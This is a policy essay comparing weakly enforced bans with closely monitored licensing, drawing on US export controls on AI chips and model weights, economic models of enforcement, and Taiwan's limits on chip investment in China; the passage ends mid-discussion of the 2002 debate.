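# Broad bans with weak enforcement and conditional permission with close monitoring: evidence for governing AI chips, model weights and training runs

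## The two designs and how they differ

A government that wants to limit a dangerous technology can choose between two designs. A broad ban forbids a class of activity, with few or no exceptions. Conditional permission allows the activity to those who meet stated conditions, typically a licence, records and inspection. Many countries use both for opioids, banning heroin but letting doctors prescribe morphine. In artificial intelligence (AI), governments face this choice over chips, trained models and the largest training runs. A government can pass a broad ban and enforce it weakly, but a licensing scheme has little effect without monitoring. In practice, policymakers may therefore have to choose between a weakly enforced ban and closely monitored permission.

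### Chips, training and model weights

AI chips are processors for the huge amount of arithmetic that machine learning requires. Many descend from graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed to draw images on screens. Data centres link thousands of these chips to supply processing power, which the industry calls compute. During training, the chips run large amounts of data, often text from the internet, through a model, and an algorithm gradually adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. The final numbers are the model's weights. They are stored as a computer file, and anyone with a copy can run the model.

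Chips are much easier to control than files. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a large training run is hard to hide because it needs thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power. Sellers can withhold chips, and inspectors can count them. A handful of companies also dominate key steps in making them. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share, and one person's use of them doesn't limit anyone else's. Sastry and colleagues caution that some specialised models may be dangerous even though they need little compute, and chip controls would miss those.

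The American case for limits rests mainly on national security. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces most export controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* cited national security when it announced controls on both chips and certain model weights in January 2025. *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, cites a New York Times report that the Chinese military sought Nvidia chips for units that develop nuclear weapons, carry out cyberattacks and design war games. Sastry and colleagues worry more broadly that anyone with enough compute, at home or abroad, could develop AI recklessly or maliciously.

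Limits also reduce sales and influence. When the Bureau of Industry and Security allowed sales of one class of chip to China in January 2026, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, argued that sales "under controlled conditions" would strengthen American technology.

### One sale under two rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) applies both designs to American sales of AI chips to China, depending on how powerful the chip is. BIS reviews licence applications case by case for chips up to roughly the class of Nvidia's H200. The ceilings are a score of 21,000 for total processing performance, the regulation's measure of computing speed, and 6,500 gigabytes a second for memory bandwidth. If a chip exceeds either ceiling, BIS starts from a presumption of denial, which is effectively a ban.

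A seller of a chip above the ceiling may still apply but has little reason to. BIS forecast about 100 more applications a year once it relaxed the policy, because companies seldom apply when they expect a refusal. An honest seller drops the sale, and the government receives no application, delivery address or list of users. A dishonest seller books the order through a company in a third country whose papers name a lawful customer. This is diversion, the movement of a lawfully made or sold item to a forbidden user or use. Investigators have to uncover it from shipping records, intelligence or a tip, and if they find enough evidence they can impose a civil penalty or refer the case to prosecutors. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, his July testimony to Congress, Kessler (2026) described the indictment of three people over a multi-billion-dollar scheme to divert servers with advanced chips through Southeast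 Asia.

To get a licence to sell H200 chips to China, the seller gives BIS the chip's specifications and the number of units that American customers have received, and shows that the export will not delay American orders. The total processing power sent to China may not exceed half of what US customers have received in the same product. The seller certifies that no military or weapons user will get the chips or use them remotely. It also collects from the buyer a description of the site's physical security and customer screening, and a list of intended remote users with ties to China, Russia or any of six other jurisdictions. A buyer that rents out computing power needs BIS's agreement to give weights trained on the chips to a user not disclosed in the licence. An independent American laboratory tests a sample of the chips before each shipment leaves.

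After delivery, an export control officer may visit the data centre. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) sets out the procedure for these visits, which BIS calls post-shipment verifications. The officer checks that the goods are there and that the buyer is using them as agreed. Analysts then rate the visit favourable, unfavourable or, if the officer could not complete it, unverified. An unfavourable rating should lead to an investigation. A buyer who fails the check or refuses the visit should go on a watch list that affects later licences.

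Unlike the ban, the permission gives BIS a named buyer and a location to check, but much of the monitoring is still only promised. The regulation commits BIS to routinely confirming the certifications, but it lets BIS choose the methods and sets no schedule of visits. A good part of the file is the buyer's description of itself, and the laboratory can confirm what a chip is but not where it ends up. The scheme had also not faced a real test by September, when Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, reported that the licensed chips were still not moving.

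### Strictness and enforcement

How much a rule forbids and how well a government enforces it are separate choices, but the first affects the cost of the second. *Design and Enforcement of Legal Standards* (Immordino and Pagano, 2003) presents a formal model in which a government makes both choices at once. A stricter standard costs firms more to obey, so they gain more by cheating and the government must spend more on inspection to prevent it. In the model, that spending rises faster than the standard does, and a government that cares about public welfare chooses a less strict standard than it would if enforcement were free.

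Crossing the two choices gives four cells, here for the sale of AI chips to China.

| | Weak enforcement | Strong enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| **Broad ban** | BIS refuses all licences, but few officers look for diversion and smugglers run little risk | BIS refuses all licences, and investigators trace shipments through third countries and punish sellers heavily |
| **Conditional permission** | BIS grants licences on the strength of paperwork, and hardly anyone visits the buyer | BIS grants licences, laboratories test the chips, officers visit the buyer, and a breach ends the supply |

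A strict rule can go unenforced without being repealed. Since November 2023 American sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. In January 2025 BIS moved this requirement into a larger regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, and in May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce that rule. Exporters asked whether the licence requirement still applied. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), BIS did not confirm that it did until May 31, 2026. FDD infers that American firms sold chips to Chinese subsidiaries in the meantime, citing a surge in orders from Southeast Asia. This is plausible, but FDD has no count of the chips, and the surge coincided with a boom in data-centre construction.

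Bans can also work with reasonable supervision. BIS forbids software from "foreign adversaries" in American passenger cars from the 2027 model year, and Kessler told Congress that several carmakers had decided to remove it after talks with the bureau. He was defending his agency's budget, so his account deserves some caution. Still, carmakers, unlike shell companies in third countries, are large, visible and dependent on the American market.

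A weakly enforced ban and a well-run licensing scheme differ in both the rule and its enforcement. If licensing produces better results, the cause may be the conditional permission or simply the closer monitoring. A fairer comparison would estimate what the same officers and money would have achieved under the other rule.

Each design makes some enforcement tasks easier, so it is not obvious which is easier to enforce. Under a licence, officers have a known address to inspect and the seller has a lawful business to lose. A complete ban simplifies proof, because any banned chip found in China is evidence of a violation, whereas under a licensing scheme smuggled chips can be mixed in with lawful ones. Immordino and Pagano found, in international data on environmental regulation, that countries with stricter standards tended to devote more resources to enforcing them, which suggests that strict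 rules are not normally neglected, at least in that field.

### The parts of enforcement

Enforcement means detecting violations, proving them and imposing a penalty, and each of these takes staff and money.

On detection, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General counted 174 post-shipment verifications against about 1.79 million exports to China and Hong Kong in fiscal year 2024, or roughly one in 10,000. The total covers all goods, so the rate for sensitive goods is presumably higher. The auditors were more troubled by BIS's handling of checks it had already approved. Of 642 checks approved over five years, 99 were still open, and 23 of those had never taken place. Managers learned of this from the audit. The bureau's case system sends no reminders, and supervisors had to look up each check by hand.

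An officer who cannot get into a building has grounds for a watch-list entry but no evidence of where the chips went. Some rules also depend on what the seller knew. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes a regulation that took effect on November 19. An exporter now needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that its chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to Chinese companies. The government must therefore prove what the exporter knew as well as where the chips went.

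In *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, David Peters (2026), who runs export enforcement at BIS, told Congress that the maximum fine is too low to deter. It is twice the value of the unlawful transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. The manufacturer Applied Materials paid the maximum in February 2026, $252 million for shipping chip-making equipment to a restricted company, which implies unlawful sales of about $126 million. A violator has to weigh the expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught and punished. Leaving prison aside, if investigators catch one unlawful sale in ten, a fine of twice the sale's value averages out at a fifth of that value, and a seller with a wide margin might accept it. Lesser sanctions also lose their force when nobody applies them. The Inspector General's auditors found 13 checks with unsatisfactory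 results after which BIS staff had failed to put the Chinese parties on the watch list.

A shortage of staff is part of the reason. In December 2024, Fortune reported a Senate committee's finding that the Commerce Department had 11 export control officers for the whole world and too few Chinese speakers. According to Tom's Hardware, a department spokesman replied that the BIS budget had been "stagnant for a decade". Funding has since begun to rise. Kessler said the enforcement unit had $122 million and 299 positions in fiscal year 2026, with 25 officials overseas, and asked for $301 million, 669 positions and 65 officials overseas. For the bureau as a whole, Mondaq reported a request of $450 million, up from $235 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would provide $414.2 million.

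Timing and visibility probably do more than thrift to explain why a legislature would back a ban for years without funding its enforcement. Politicians can announce a ban at once, but its inspectors need a new appropriation every year, in a bill that also funds the FBI and NASA. The violations that a small agency misses don't embarrass politicians, because nobody hears about them. Thrift is a poor explanation in this case because, by Peters's figures, the enforcement unit cost $87 million in fiscal year 2025 and brought in about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution. Responsibility is also divided, since BIS wrote the chip restrictions under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and Congress sets the bureau's budget.

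Economists also have a less charitable explanation, the "tollbooth view", in which officials write strict rules to collect bribes from those who break them. Immordino and Pagano's environmental data do not fit this view, because countries with stricter rules were less corrupt.

### Four yardsticks

Four questions help compare rules for things as different as nerve gas and graphics chips. The most direct is how much of the forbidden activity continued. It is also the hardest to answer, because violators hide and the number of cases found depends on how hard anyone looked. Kessler reported that BIS penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, but the total alone doesn't show whether this reflects more violations, more enforcement or a few very large settlements.

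A separate question is how many buyers the regulator could identify, how many sites it could enter, and how soon it would notice a loss. A regulator with good information may still fail to act, as the unfinished checks in China show, but a regulator without any cannot tell whether it is succeeding.

Both designs also prevent some lawful use. A ban stops harmless sales that would otherwise have gone ahead, while a licensing scheme delays sales and discourages some firms from applying. A long enough delay has the same effect on the applicant as a ban. The law firm Miller & Chevalier noted that BIS processed licences more slowly on average between the start of 2025 and mid-2026, amid staff turnover and a long government shutdown.

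The last point of comparison is whether the rule survived. In January 2025, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up a worldwide licensing system for chips and controlled some model weights. Companies and allied governments protested, and four months later BIS said it would not enforce the rule. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS formally removed most of the rule, including the export classification for model weights, in November 2026.

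## What models of enforcement predict

### The decision to comply

Most economic work on enforcement starts from Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968. Becker assumed that a person commits an offence when it offers a higher expected benefit than other uses of the same time and money. Offenders need no special psychology in this account. They just face different costs and benefits from other people. For a regulated firm the assumption gives a short condition, which Heyes (1998), in *Making Things Stick*, a survey of environmental enforcement, writes as

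c ≤ π × P

A firm that cares only about profit and is indifferent to risk complies when its cost of complying, c, is no greater than the expected penalty, πP. Here π is the chance that the regulator detects and punishes a violation, and P is the penalty.

Only the product of π and P matters to such a firm. A 50% chance of a $1 million fine deters it as well as a 1% chance of a $50 million fine, but the rare, heavy fine is far cheaper for the government, because inspectors and courts cost money while fines only transfer it. In Becker's model, the government minimises the combined cost of the harm, of catching and convicting offenders, and of punishing them. If offenders are indifferent to risk, the government should push the chance of conviction towards zero and raise the fine to match. The argument is stronger if offenders dislike risk, since the gamble also deters them. The argument fails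 for offenders who like risk. Becker thought American data on seven felonies suggested that offenders do like risk, because the chance of conviction usually had more effect on crime than the severity of the punishment did.

The best theoretical defence of a broad ban with few inspectors is probably that very heavy punishment makes up for rare detection. In practice, punishment is limited. Becker noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict, and a government cannot collect more than the offender owns. A later survey, *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes 2000), cites evidence from Ringleb and Wiggins that American corporations put their riskiest activities into subsidiaries with few assets, to protect the parent company's money. A shell company that buys servers for resale is a purer case of this. Inspectors also make mistakes, and the larger the fine, the greater the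 injustice to a firm that had complied.

Once the penalty reaches its ceiling, only better detection can add deterrence. The maximum American export fine is usually twice the value of the sale. If a seller keeps half the price as profit, that fine alone will deter them only if investigators catch at least one sale in four.

### How a stricter rule can achieve less

W. Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser argued in 1979 that forbidding more can backfire when a government cannot raise the expected penalty. They concluded that an agency without the resources to secure full compliance should usually choose a less strict standard than it would if it had them. According to Jones (1989), *Standard setting with incomplete enforcement revisited*, their model uses a lump-sum penalty that is the same for every violation, however large.

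A hypothetical example shows why. Each firm in an industry must cut a harmful activity by a fraction s, where s = 0.5 means halving it and s = 1 is a ban. Complying costs a firm c × s², where c is spread evenly across firms from 0 to 1. A firm that falls short by any amount faces an expected penalty of 0.25.

If the standard is 0.5, even the firm with the highest costs pays 1 × 0.25 = 0.25 to comply, which equals the expected penalty, so every firm complies and the industry halves the activity. Under a ban, compliance costs c, so only the quarter of firms with c at or below 0.25 comply. The rest cut nothing, because the penalty is the same for a small violation as for a large one. The total reduction is 0.25, half of what the 0.5 standard achieves.

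The ban fails in the first case because the expected penalty is too small. If the expected penalty were 1, every firm would obey the ban and the activity would stop. The strictest standard that all firms in this industry will meet is the square root of the expected penalty. Any further tightening loses more from the firms that stop complying than it gains from those that continue.

The firms with the highest compliance costs drop out. Under a technology ban, those would be the buyers and sellers with the most to gain from the technology, and they may well include the people the government most wanted to stop.

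### When the penalty grows with the violation

Jones replied that the advice to hold back depends on the shape of the penalty. Suppose firms in the same industry expect to pay 0.25 per unit of shortfall, so a firm that gets halfway to a standard of 1 expects to pay 0.125. Each firm then keeps cutting until further reduction would cost more than it saves in penalties. The marginal cost of a reduction a is 2ca, so the firm stops at a = 0.125/c, or at the standard if it gets there first. The average reduction across all firms is about 0.30 when the standard is 0.5 and about 0.38 when it is 1.

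| Expected penalty | Standard | Firms in full compliance | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 for any shortfall | 0.5 | 100% | 0.50 |
| 0.25 for any shortfall | 1 (ban) | 25% | 0.25 |
| 1 for any shortfall | 1 (ban) | 100% | 1.00 |
| 0.25 per unit of shortfall | 0.5 | 25% | 0.30 |
| 0.25 per unit of shortfall | 1 (ban) | 12.5% | 0.38 |

With the proportional penalty, the ban achieves more than the milder standard even though half as many firms fully comply with it. Jones reached the opposite conclusion to Viscusi and Zeckhauser. After reviewing American inspection and penalty policies, she suggested that under the environmental statutes of the time, agencies should make up for scarce resources with stricter standards.

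In the example, the whole gain comes from firms with low costs. Any firm with c above 0.25 cuts exactly as much under the ban as under the milder rule. In a model by Kambhu, which Heyes describes, such firms cut less under a stricter standard because they can pay lawyers to argue the fine down. A stricter standard exposes a violator to a larger fine, so the firm spends more on lawyers, and each further unit of violation then costs it less. This result depends partly on Kambhu's assumption that the penalty is proportional to the shortfall. Under other assumptions, legal spending might only reduce the benefit of a stricter rule.

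American export penalties combine fixed penalties with ones that grow with the offence. The maximum civil fine is flat for small sales and rises with the value of larger ones. Losing an export licence is closer to a fixed penalty, because a seller that risks its licence by illegally shipping a hundred chips faces the same loss if it ships a thousand. Under the principle economists call marginal deterrence, how far a firm goes once it has decided to break a rule depends on how fast the penalty rises with the offence.

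### What strictness costs

A stricter standard can require much more enforcement. In Immordino and Pagano's model, the chance of detection must be at least the cost of compliance divided by the largest penalty available. Suppose the largest penalty in the invented industry is 2, again as a lump sum. Holding every firm to a standard of 0.5 then takes a 12.5% chance of detection. Holding every firm to a ban, which is twice as strict, takes a 50% chance, four times as high. The enforcement budget has to more than quadruple, because each additional inspector adds less to the chance of detection than the last.

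Economists therefore call strictness and enforcement complements. By the same reasoning, Immordino and Pagano conclude that richer countries can afford stricter standards, and that a well-meaning government should set milder ones where officials take bribes. Bribery is a particular problem for export bans because they depend partly on customs officers in transit countries, whose pay and honesty the exporting government does not control.

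Immordino and Pagano also assume that the government commits to a level of inspection in advance and that firms believe it. An agency whose budget the legislature votes on every year cannot make that commitment firmly. It usually cannot change the fine either, because statute sets it. *Setting Standards for Credible Compliance and Law Enforcement*, which models the incentives of enforcers as well as those of firms, finds that when penalties are fixed, adjusting the standard can substitute for adjusting the fine. An agency with a low maximum fine might therefore do better to set a less demanding standard.

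### Laws that conflict with custom

In all these models the regulator finds violations by itself, but real agencies rely heavily on tips. Acemoglu and Jackson (2017), in *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws*, model what happens when the tips stop.

In one model, each person chooses how far to go in some behaviour, such as tax evasion, and then meets a business partner at random. The law caps the behaviour. Both partners lose out when their behaviour differs, so a law-abiding person gains by reporting a partner who breaks the law, whom the authorities will fine and force down to the legal limit. People who are breaking the law themselves stay quiet, because a report might lead inspectors to investigate them too. If a law forbids what most people already do, few of them can safely report anyone. Violations then become safer, so more people commit them and even fewer can report.

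A tighter law then restrains those who obey it but reduces their number. Heavier fines reduce the number of violators, but those who remain break the law by a wider margin, because they choose their behaviour hoping to meet partners like themselves. When Acemoglu and Jackson extend the model over generations, tightening the law abruptly produces widespread lawbreaking, while tightening it in small steps can change custom too. Harsh rules can also weaken the enforcement of other laws. If harsh rules on small-scale drug offences turn many of a neighbourhood's residents into lawbreakers, the police lose witnesses to theft and gang crime.

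Much of this may not apply to smuggling. Acemoglu and Jackson list smuggling among the activities in which offenders mostly deal with one another, so private reports are less useful to begin with. Reports are more likely when a smuggler has to deal with an honest firm, such as a distributor or a freight company. The model fits better when a ban would cover something many people in a field do openly, such as publishing model weights.

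### Many small harms and one large one

The total reduction in a harmful activity is a sensible measure of a rule's success when the harm grows with quantity. Each tonne of a pollutant adds some damage, and each smuggled chip adds some computing power. A rule that stops 90% of the trade prevents a large part of the harm, and the government can tolerate the rest.

A single violation is enough to cause some harms. One laboratory could release a dangerous virus, and one leak can make a model's weights impossible to recall. Suppose that 100 actors could each cause such a harm, and that each has a 1% chance of violating the rule, independently of the others. The chance that all of them comply is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one violation is 63%. A 99% compliance rate would be very good for a pollution rule, but here each actor's chance of violating would have to fall to about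 one in 2,000 to bring the overall risk down to 5%.

The chance of at least one violation depends on whether the actors' risks are independent. If all the actors rely on the same faulty security software, that chance is lower than it would be with independent risks of the same size, but several violations may happen at once.

For harms of this kind, the argument for a milder standard is much weaker. A milder rule doesn't help, even if everyone obeys it, when the activity it permits can already cause the disaster, though a ban that a quarter of firms obey doesn't help much either. The risk depends on how many actors are capable of the harm and how likely each of them is to cause it. A ban may leave fewer capable actors. But if it reduced their number from 100 to 10, and those 10 worked in secret and each had a 10% chance of causing the harm, the overall risk would be 65%, slightly higher than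 before. Permission probably leaves more capable actors, so its success depends on whether monitoring makes each of them much safer.

Becker's argument that heavier punishment can make up for less detection also fails when the violation causes an irreversible disaster. A fine repairs nothing, and the offender could not pay for the damage anyway. Someone willing to cause a catastrophe may not care about punishment. The regulator has to intervene earlier, by checking the steps that lead up to the violation, such as purchases of equipment or access to files.

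### The case for a ban

A ban can make violations easier to recognise. In *A Reason for Quantity Regulation*, Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) argue that governments often limit quantities, even though standard economic advice favours taxes, because violations of a quantity limit can be easier to discover than unpaid taxes. One of their examples is the blue law, which typically restricts Sunday trading. Anyone who walks past an open shop can see the violation, whereas an inspector would need the shop's accounts to find an unpaid tax on Sunday sales.

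A complete ban also reduces the work of enforcement if people can see the forbidden item and tell it apart from lawful ones. A shop that illegally opens on Sunday has to let customers know it is open, but a chip in a locked data centre can serve users anywhere without revealing where it is. The ban's simple test for a violation is of little use to an inspector who never gets inside.

Bans may also be harder to weaken through negotiation than conditional permission. Garvie and Keeler (1994), in *Incomplete enforcement with endogenous regulatory choice*, contrast two styles of enforcement that earlier writers had observed. In "deterrence" regimes, firms conceal what they do, violations are expensive to discover, and regulators prosecute vigorously. In "compliance" regimes, regulators and firms are in frequent contact, and regulators tolerate some continuing violations while firms improve on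 a negotiated timetable. Each concession may be reasonable, but after enough of them the original conditions may no longer restrain anyone. A ban without exceptions gives firms less to negotiate over, though a government can still drop it.

The last argument for bans is stigma. Firms often obey rules even when the expected penalty is too small to explain why. *Monitoring and Enforcement of Environmental Policy* (Cohen, 1998), a review of the field, reports that the median administrative fine from the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1995 was only $5,000 to $10,000. Yet one study it covers put average compliance among American pulp and paper mills at 75% in the early 1980s. Cohen's possible explanations include concern for the company's image, pressure from neighbours and managers' belief that compliance is right. A flat ban may strengthen such motives by making an activity seem disreputable,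 whereas a licence would make it seem normal.

The most impressive example Acemoglu and Jackson give of a law overturning a custom is federal civil rights legislation in the American South, where racial discrimination was still common in the late 1950s. They attribute the change to enforcement, so the example is poor evidence that an unenforced ban can create a stigma. Stigma also depends on the audience. A buyer whose government regards a foreign export ban as hostile may lose no standing at home by evading it.

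### The case for permission

People who have a lawful way to get what they want have less reason to hide what they do. Nowell and Shogren's model, which Heyes also reviews, covers a firm that can dispose of waste legally or dump it, and can spend money contesting any charge. In the model, cheaper legal disposal always reduces dumping, but a higher fine or a greater chance of one may increase it, because the firm puts more effort into fighting the case. Cohen reports a related estimate by Sigman that banning legal disposal of used oil and requiring owners to reuse or recycle it would significantly increase illegal dumping, and that the dumped oil would be more hazardous than the legal disposal had been.

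The comparison with technology is limited in two ways. Someone with a barrel of used oil has to do something with it, whereas a chip maker can decline a sale. A lawful option also attracts only those whose needs it meets. A company that wants chips for a commercial service may accept inspections, but a weapons laboratory, which could not get a licence if it stated its purpose honestly, will keep smuggling.

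Conditional permission also produces records, including firms' reports of their own violations. In the standard analysis by Kaplow and Shavell, which Heyes summarises, self-reporting saves money because the regulator does not have to detect violations that firms admit. It can send its inspectors where the reports look wrong. But firms may report falsely, and Livernois and McKenna found that raising pollution penalties can increase pollution by weakening the incentive to report honestly. A licensing scheme therefore needs to penalise breaches that licensees report much less than breaches they conceal.

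A licence also gives its holder something to lose. Cohen describes a scheme, which Harrington and others developed, that supervises firms lightly if they passed their last inspection. Firms that failed face some combination of more frequent inspections, tougher standards and higher fines. Fear of this stricter treatment raises compliance without raising the average inspection rate, an effect Harrington called "enforcement leverage".

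Some invented figures show how large this effect could be. The seller in the earlier example had a one-in-ten chance of detection and an expected fine of a fifth of the sale's value. If detection also ends a licence whose future profits are worth ten times the sale, the expected penalty rises to 1.2 times the sale's value, with no more inspectors and no higher fine. The expected penalty stays at a fifth for a shell company that will dissolve after one deal, because it has no future profits to lose.

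Licensed firms can also deceive inspectors. Heyes discusses firms that invest in making their plants hard to inspect, for instance by building harmless dummy sections so that the offending part is harder to find. In his model, more frequent inspections lead firms to spend more on concealment, while more thorough inspections lead them to make their plants easier to inspect. He therefore recommends fewer but more thorough inspections than the usual theory does. On this view, a regulator of data centres would learn more from one visit in which engineers test the machines than from several in which an officer counts them.

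In Garvie and Keeler's model, compliance regimes suit regulators with cheap monitoring and weak powers to punish, and deterrence regimes suit those with expensive monitoring and strong penalties. These styles are not the same as permission and prohibition, since a regulator can prosecute licensees harshly or negotiate with people who break a ban, so the model is only a rough guide to where each approach belongs. Still, it gives regulators a reason to consider the cost of monitoring firms, which may matter more than how much the rule forbids. The weakly enforced ban in the earlier two-by-two table has neither cheap monitoring nor strong penalties.

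### What a high compliance rate can hide

Compliance rates are often poor data for settling the argument. Heyes points out that an official figure of 70% compliance means that inspectors have failed to establish a violation at 70% of firms, so the published rate may well rise when inspectors do less. He cites a 1979 federal audit in which only 3% of the American plants listed as complying with air pollution limits were actually complying. Cohen, apparently describing the same audit, gives 200 out of 921, or about 22%. The figures differ too much to rely on either, but both suggest that the official list was badly wrong.

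Even accurate compliance rates can mislead. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) responds to scholars who had found that states usually keep their treaties with little enforcement. Those scholars attributed most violations to vague wording, lack of capacity or changed circumstances, and concluded that consultation and technical help would work better than punishment.

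Downs and his co-authors compare this with a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts. She finds that orchestras with few rehearsals make no more mistakes than those with many, and decides that rehearsals are useless. But the under-rehearsed orchestras chose easier music. Governments choose treaties in a similar way, rarely spending years negotiating one they expect the parties to break. A good compliance record may therefore show only that the treaty required little.

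The paper defines the depth of an agreement as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In its model of a trade treaty, two countries would each charge a 100% tariff if left alone. As the agreed cut gets larger, the gain from cheating rises faster than the benefit of the treaty. A threat to suspend cooperation for two periods can support a 5% cut, but even a threat to suspend it forever cannot support a cut of more than about 37%.

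Downs and colleagues find some support for this in history. The SALT II arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union reduced launchers and bombers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. In trade, where commitments became deeper, governments also strengthened enforcement by making it harder for a losing party to block retaliation. The later START agreement fits their argument less well, since it cut warheads by 40% without strong enforcement provisions. They reply that the Soviet system was collapsing, so past behaviour was no longer a good guide to what would have happened without a treaty. That may be right, but their test depends heavily on that estimate, which nobody can check.

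The same test applies to domestic rules. A licensing scheme with 98% compliance may have changed very little if its conditions match what firms already did, and a ban on something hardly anyone wants will also show high compliance. A simple count of violations would rank the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s below a treaty that limited nothing. Downs and his co-authors describe it as both the most ambitious arms control agreement ever made and the one with the most compliance problems. Japan, Italy and the United States all built ships above the agreed or announced sizes.

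## Taiwan's limits on chip investment in China since 1996

Taiwan has applied both designs to its chip industry. From 1996 to 2002 it banned its companies from making chips in China, and since then it has allowed some plants there under conditions. The rules mattered most to foundries, which manufacture chips that other firms design. In the early 2000s two Taiwanese companies, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) and United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), held about two-thirds of the world foundry market. China was their most promising new market, but it also claims Taiwan as its territory and threatens to take it by force.

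### "No haste, be patient"

President Lee Teng-hui's government adopted a policy called "no haste, be patient" in 1996, after a wave of investment in China ended in a string of Taiwanese bankruptcies. According to *Taiwan's Dilemma Across the Strait* (Yang and Hung, 2003), the policy capped each investment in China at $50 million and barred Taiwanese firms from making a range of electronic goods there, including semiconductors. Ryu (2001) reported for Voice of America that the cap was meant to keep enough investment money in Taiwan. Yang and Hung write that Taiwan also wanted to stop China from gaining a technological advantage.

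The "no haste" policy was conditional permission for most industries but a ban for chip plants. Chen Po-chih, an economic policymaker in the incoming government, told the Taipei Times (2000) that it did "not mean that all investments in China are forbidden". Min-Yen Chiang and Robert Muggah, writing in Asia Times in 2024, say that "no haste", which they date to 1993, replaced a weakly enforced ban with careful screening. Their account fits industries in which officials reviewed applications, but not chip manufacturing, which stayed forbidden until 2002.

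Taiwanese companies could easily evade the cap by setting up a holding company in the Virgin Islands or the Cayman Islands and investing in China through it. *Economic Relations Between Taiwan and China* (Tung 2004) reports that Taiwan's government had counted $26.6 billion of Taiwanese investment in China by the end of 2002, while the governor of Taiwan's central bank put the real total at about $66.8 billion. A year earlier, the trade magazine Site Selection (2001) had cited analysts who thought it was closer to $100 billion. China's own figure, $35.2 billion by June 2003, was probably also too low because it missed investment made through offshore holding companies. The Virgin Islands ranked as the fifth-largest investor in China, with $27.7 billion.

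These estimates cover every industry, so they don't measure how much chip investment escaped the ban, but they suggest that officials had no record of more than half the money. Tung also reports that the share of Taiwanese information technology goods made in China rose from 14% in 1995 to 63% in 2003. The policy was in force for most of that period, so it can't have slowed this shift much.

Chip production moved more slowly, but the ban was only one possible reason. A chip plant costs far more than an assembly line and is harder to hide. It also works best near other plants, where it can share engineers and suppliers.

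### How SMIC got started

The ban restricted Taiwanese companies, but China's most important foundry, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), was not founded as one. Richard Chang, who had run a foundry in Taiwan until TSMC bought it, founded SMIC in 2000 in the Zhangjiang technology park in Shanghai. He used foreign and Chinese capital and brought in many managers and engineers from Taiwan. Grace, a second foundry with Taiwanese connections, started in the same park at about the same time.

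Much of a foundry's expertise lies with its engineers, who know which adjustments raise the share of working chips and which mistakes ruin a batch. An engineer who left a job in Taiwan for one in Shanghai took that knowledge with him without making any investment. According to Yang and Hung, TSMC sued a former employee working at SMIC after an allegation that he had passed on plant schematics and perhaps manufacturing recipes. SMIC denied the report.

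In April 2002 the cabinet tried to close this gap with a law to stop high-tech staff from working for Chinese companies. Most of Taiwan's information technology firms objected strongly. Twenty years later, Pan, Deng and Cao still found tens of thousands of Taiwanese engineers in China's chip industry (*US-China tech war*). One senior manager they interviewed said his salary had tripled in two years.

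### The bargain of 2001 and 2002

By the summer of 2001, Taiwan was in recession, and both Taiwan and China were about to join the World Trade Organization. President Chen Shui-bian called a conference of politicians, business leaders, academics and workers, who agreed on 322 measures that August. The government's planning council proposed replacing the "no haste, be patient" policy with "active opening, effective management", which would let companies invest in China more freely while officials reviewed their projects and accounts.

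The conference also agreed that companies already in China without permission could legalise their investments retroactively. An amnesty like this gives a regulator names and addresses it didn't have. Tung's figures imply that the official total had reached about $32 billion by July 2003, a fifth more than seven months earlier, and some of the increase may have been old investment declared for the first time. But a firm that expects a second amnesty has less reason to wait for permission.

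The argument over chip plants went on for another seven months, mostly about the size of wafers, the silicon discs on which many chips are made at once. A 12-inch wafer has 2.25 times the area of an 8-inch one, so each chip made on it costs less. The newest plants in Taiwan used 12-inch wafers, and the foundries wanted to move 8-inch production to China.

Supporters argued that the foundries would lose Chinese customers to competitors if they stayed out of China. TSMC's chairman, Morris Chang, said the company had to make wafers in China to enter the Chinese market. Building a plant in Shanghai cost about 35% less than in Taiwan, and Chinese suppliers had met only 14.5% of the country's demand for chips in 1999. The economics minister said 30% of Taiwan's wafer facilities were idle, so moving them would eliminate no jobs. Supporters also expected the advanced plants to stay in Taiwan, partly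 because its infrastructure was better and partly because the United States restricted the export to China of equipment for making finer chips.

Opponents feared that Taiwan would lose money, jobs and core technology to a hostile neighbour. In March 2002, nearly 1,000 people joined a protest led by an engineers' association. A research institute estimated that about 18,000 jobs would disappear by 2005 if new 12-inch plants didn't replace the departing 8-inch ones. Tsai Ing-wen, who then ran the government's China policy and later became president, compared the two foundries to tigers that would eat the rabbits in China and then "come back and eat the Taiwanese rabbits".

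The two sides disagreed about whether suppliers and testing companies would follow the foundries to China. If they did, Taiwan would lose the cluster that made its plants efficient, and a rule about wafer size would not bring it back. If they stayed, Taiwan could give up its ageing plants with little loss. Neither side could prove its forecast. In a public opinion poll that April, 27% supported lifting the ban, 30% opposed lifting it and 33% did not know enough to answer.

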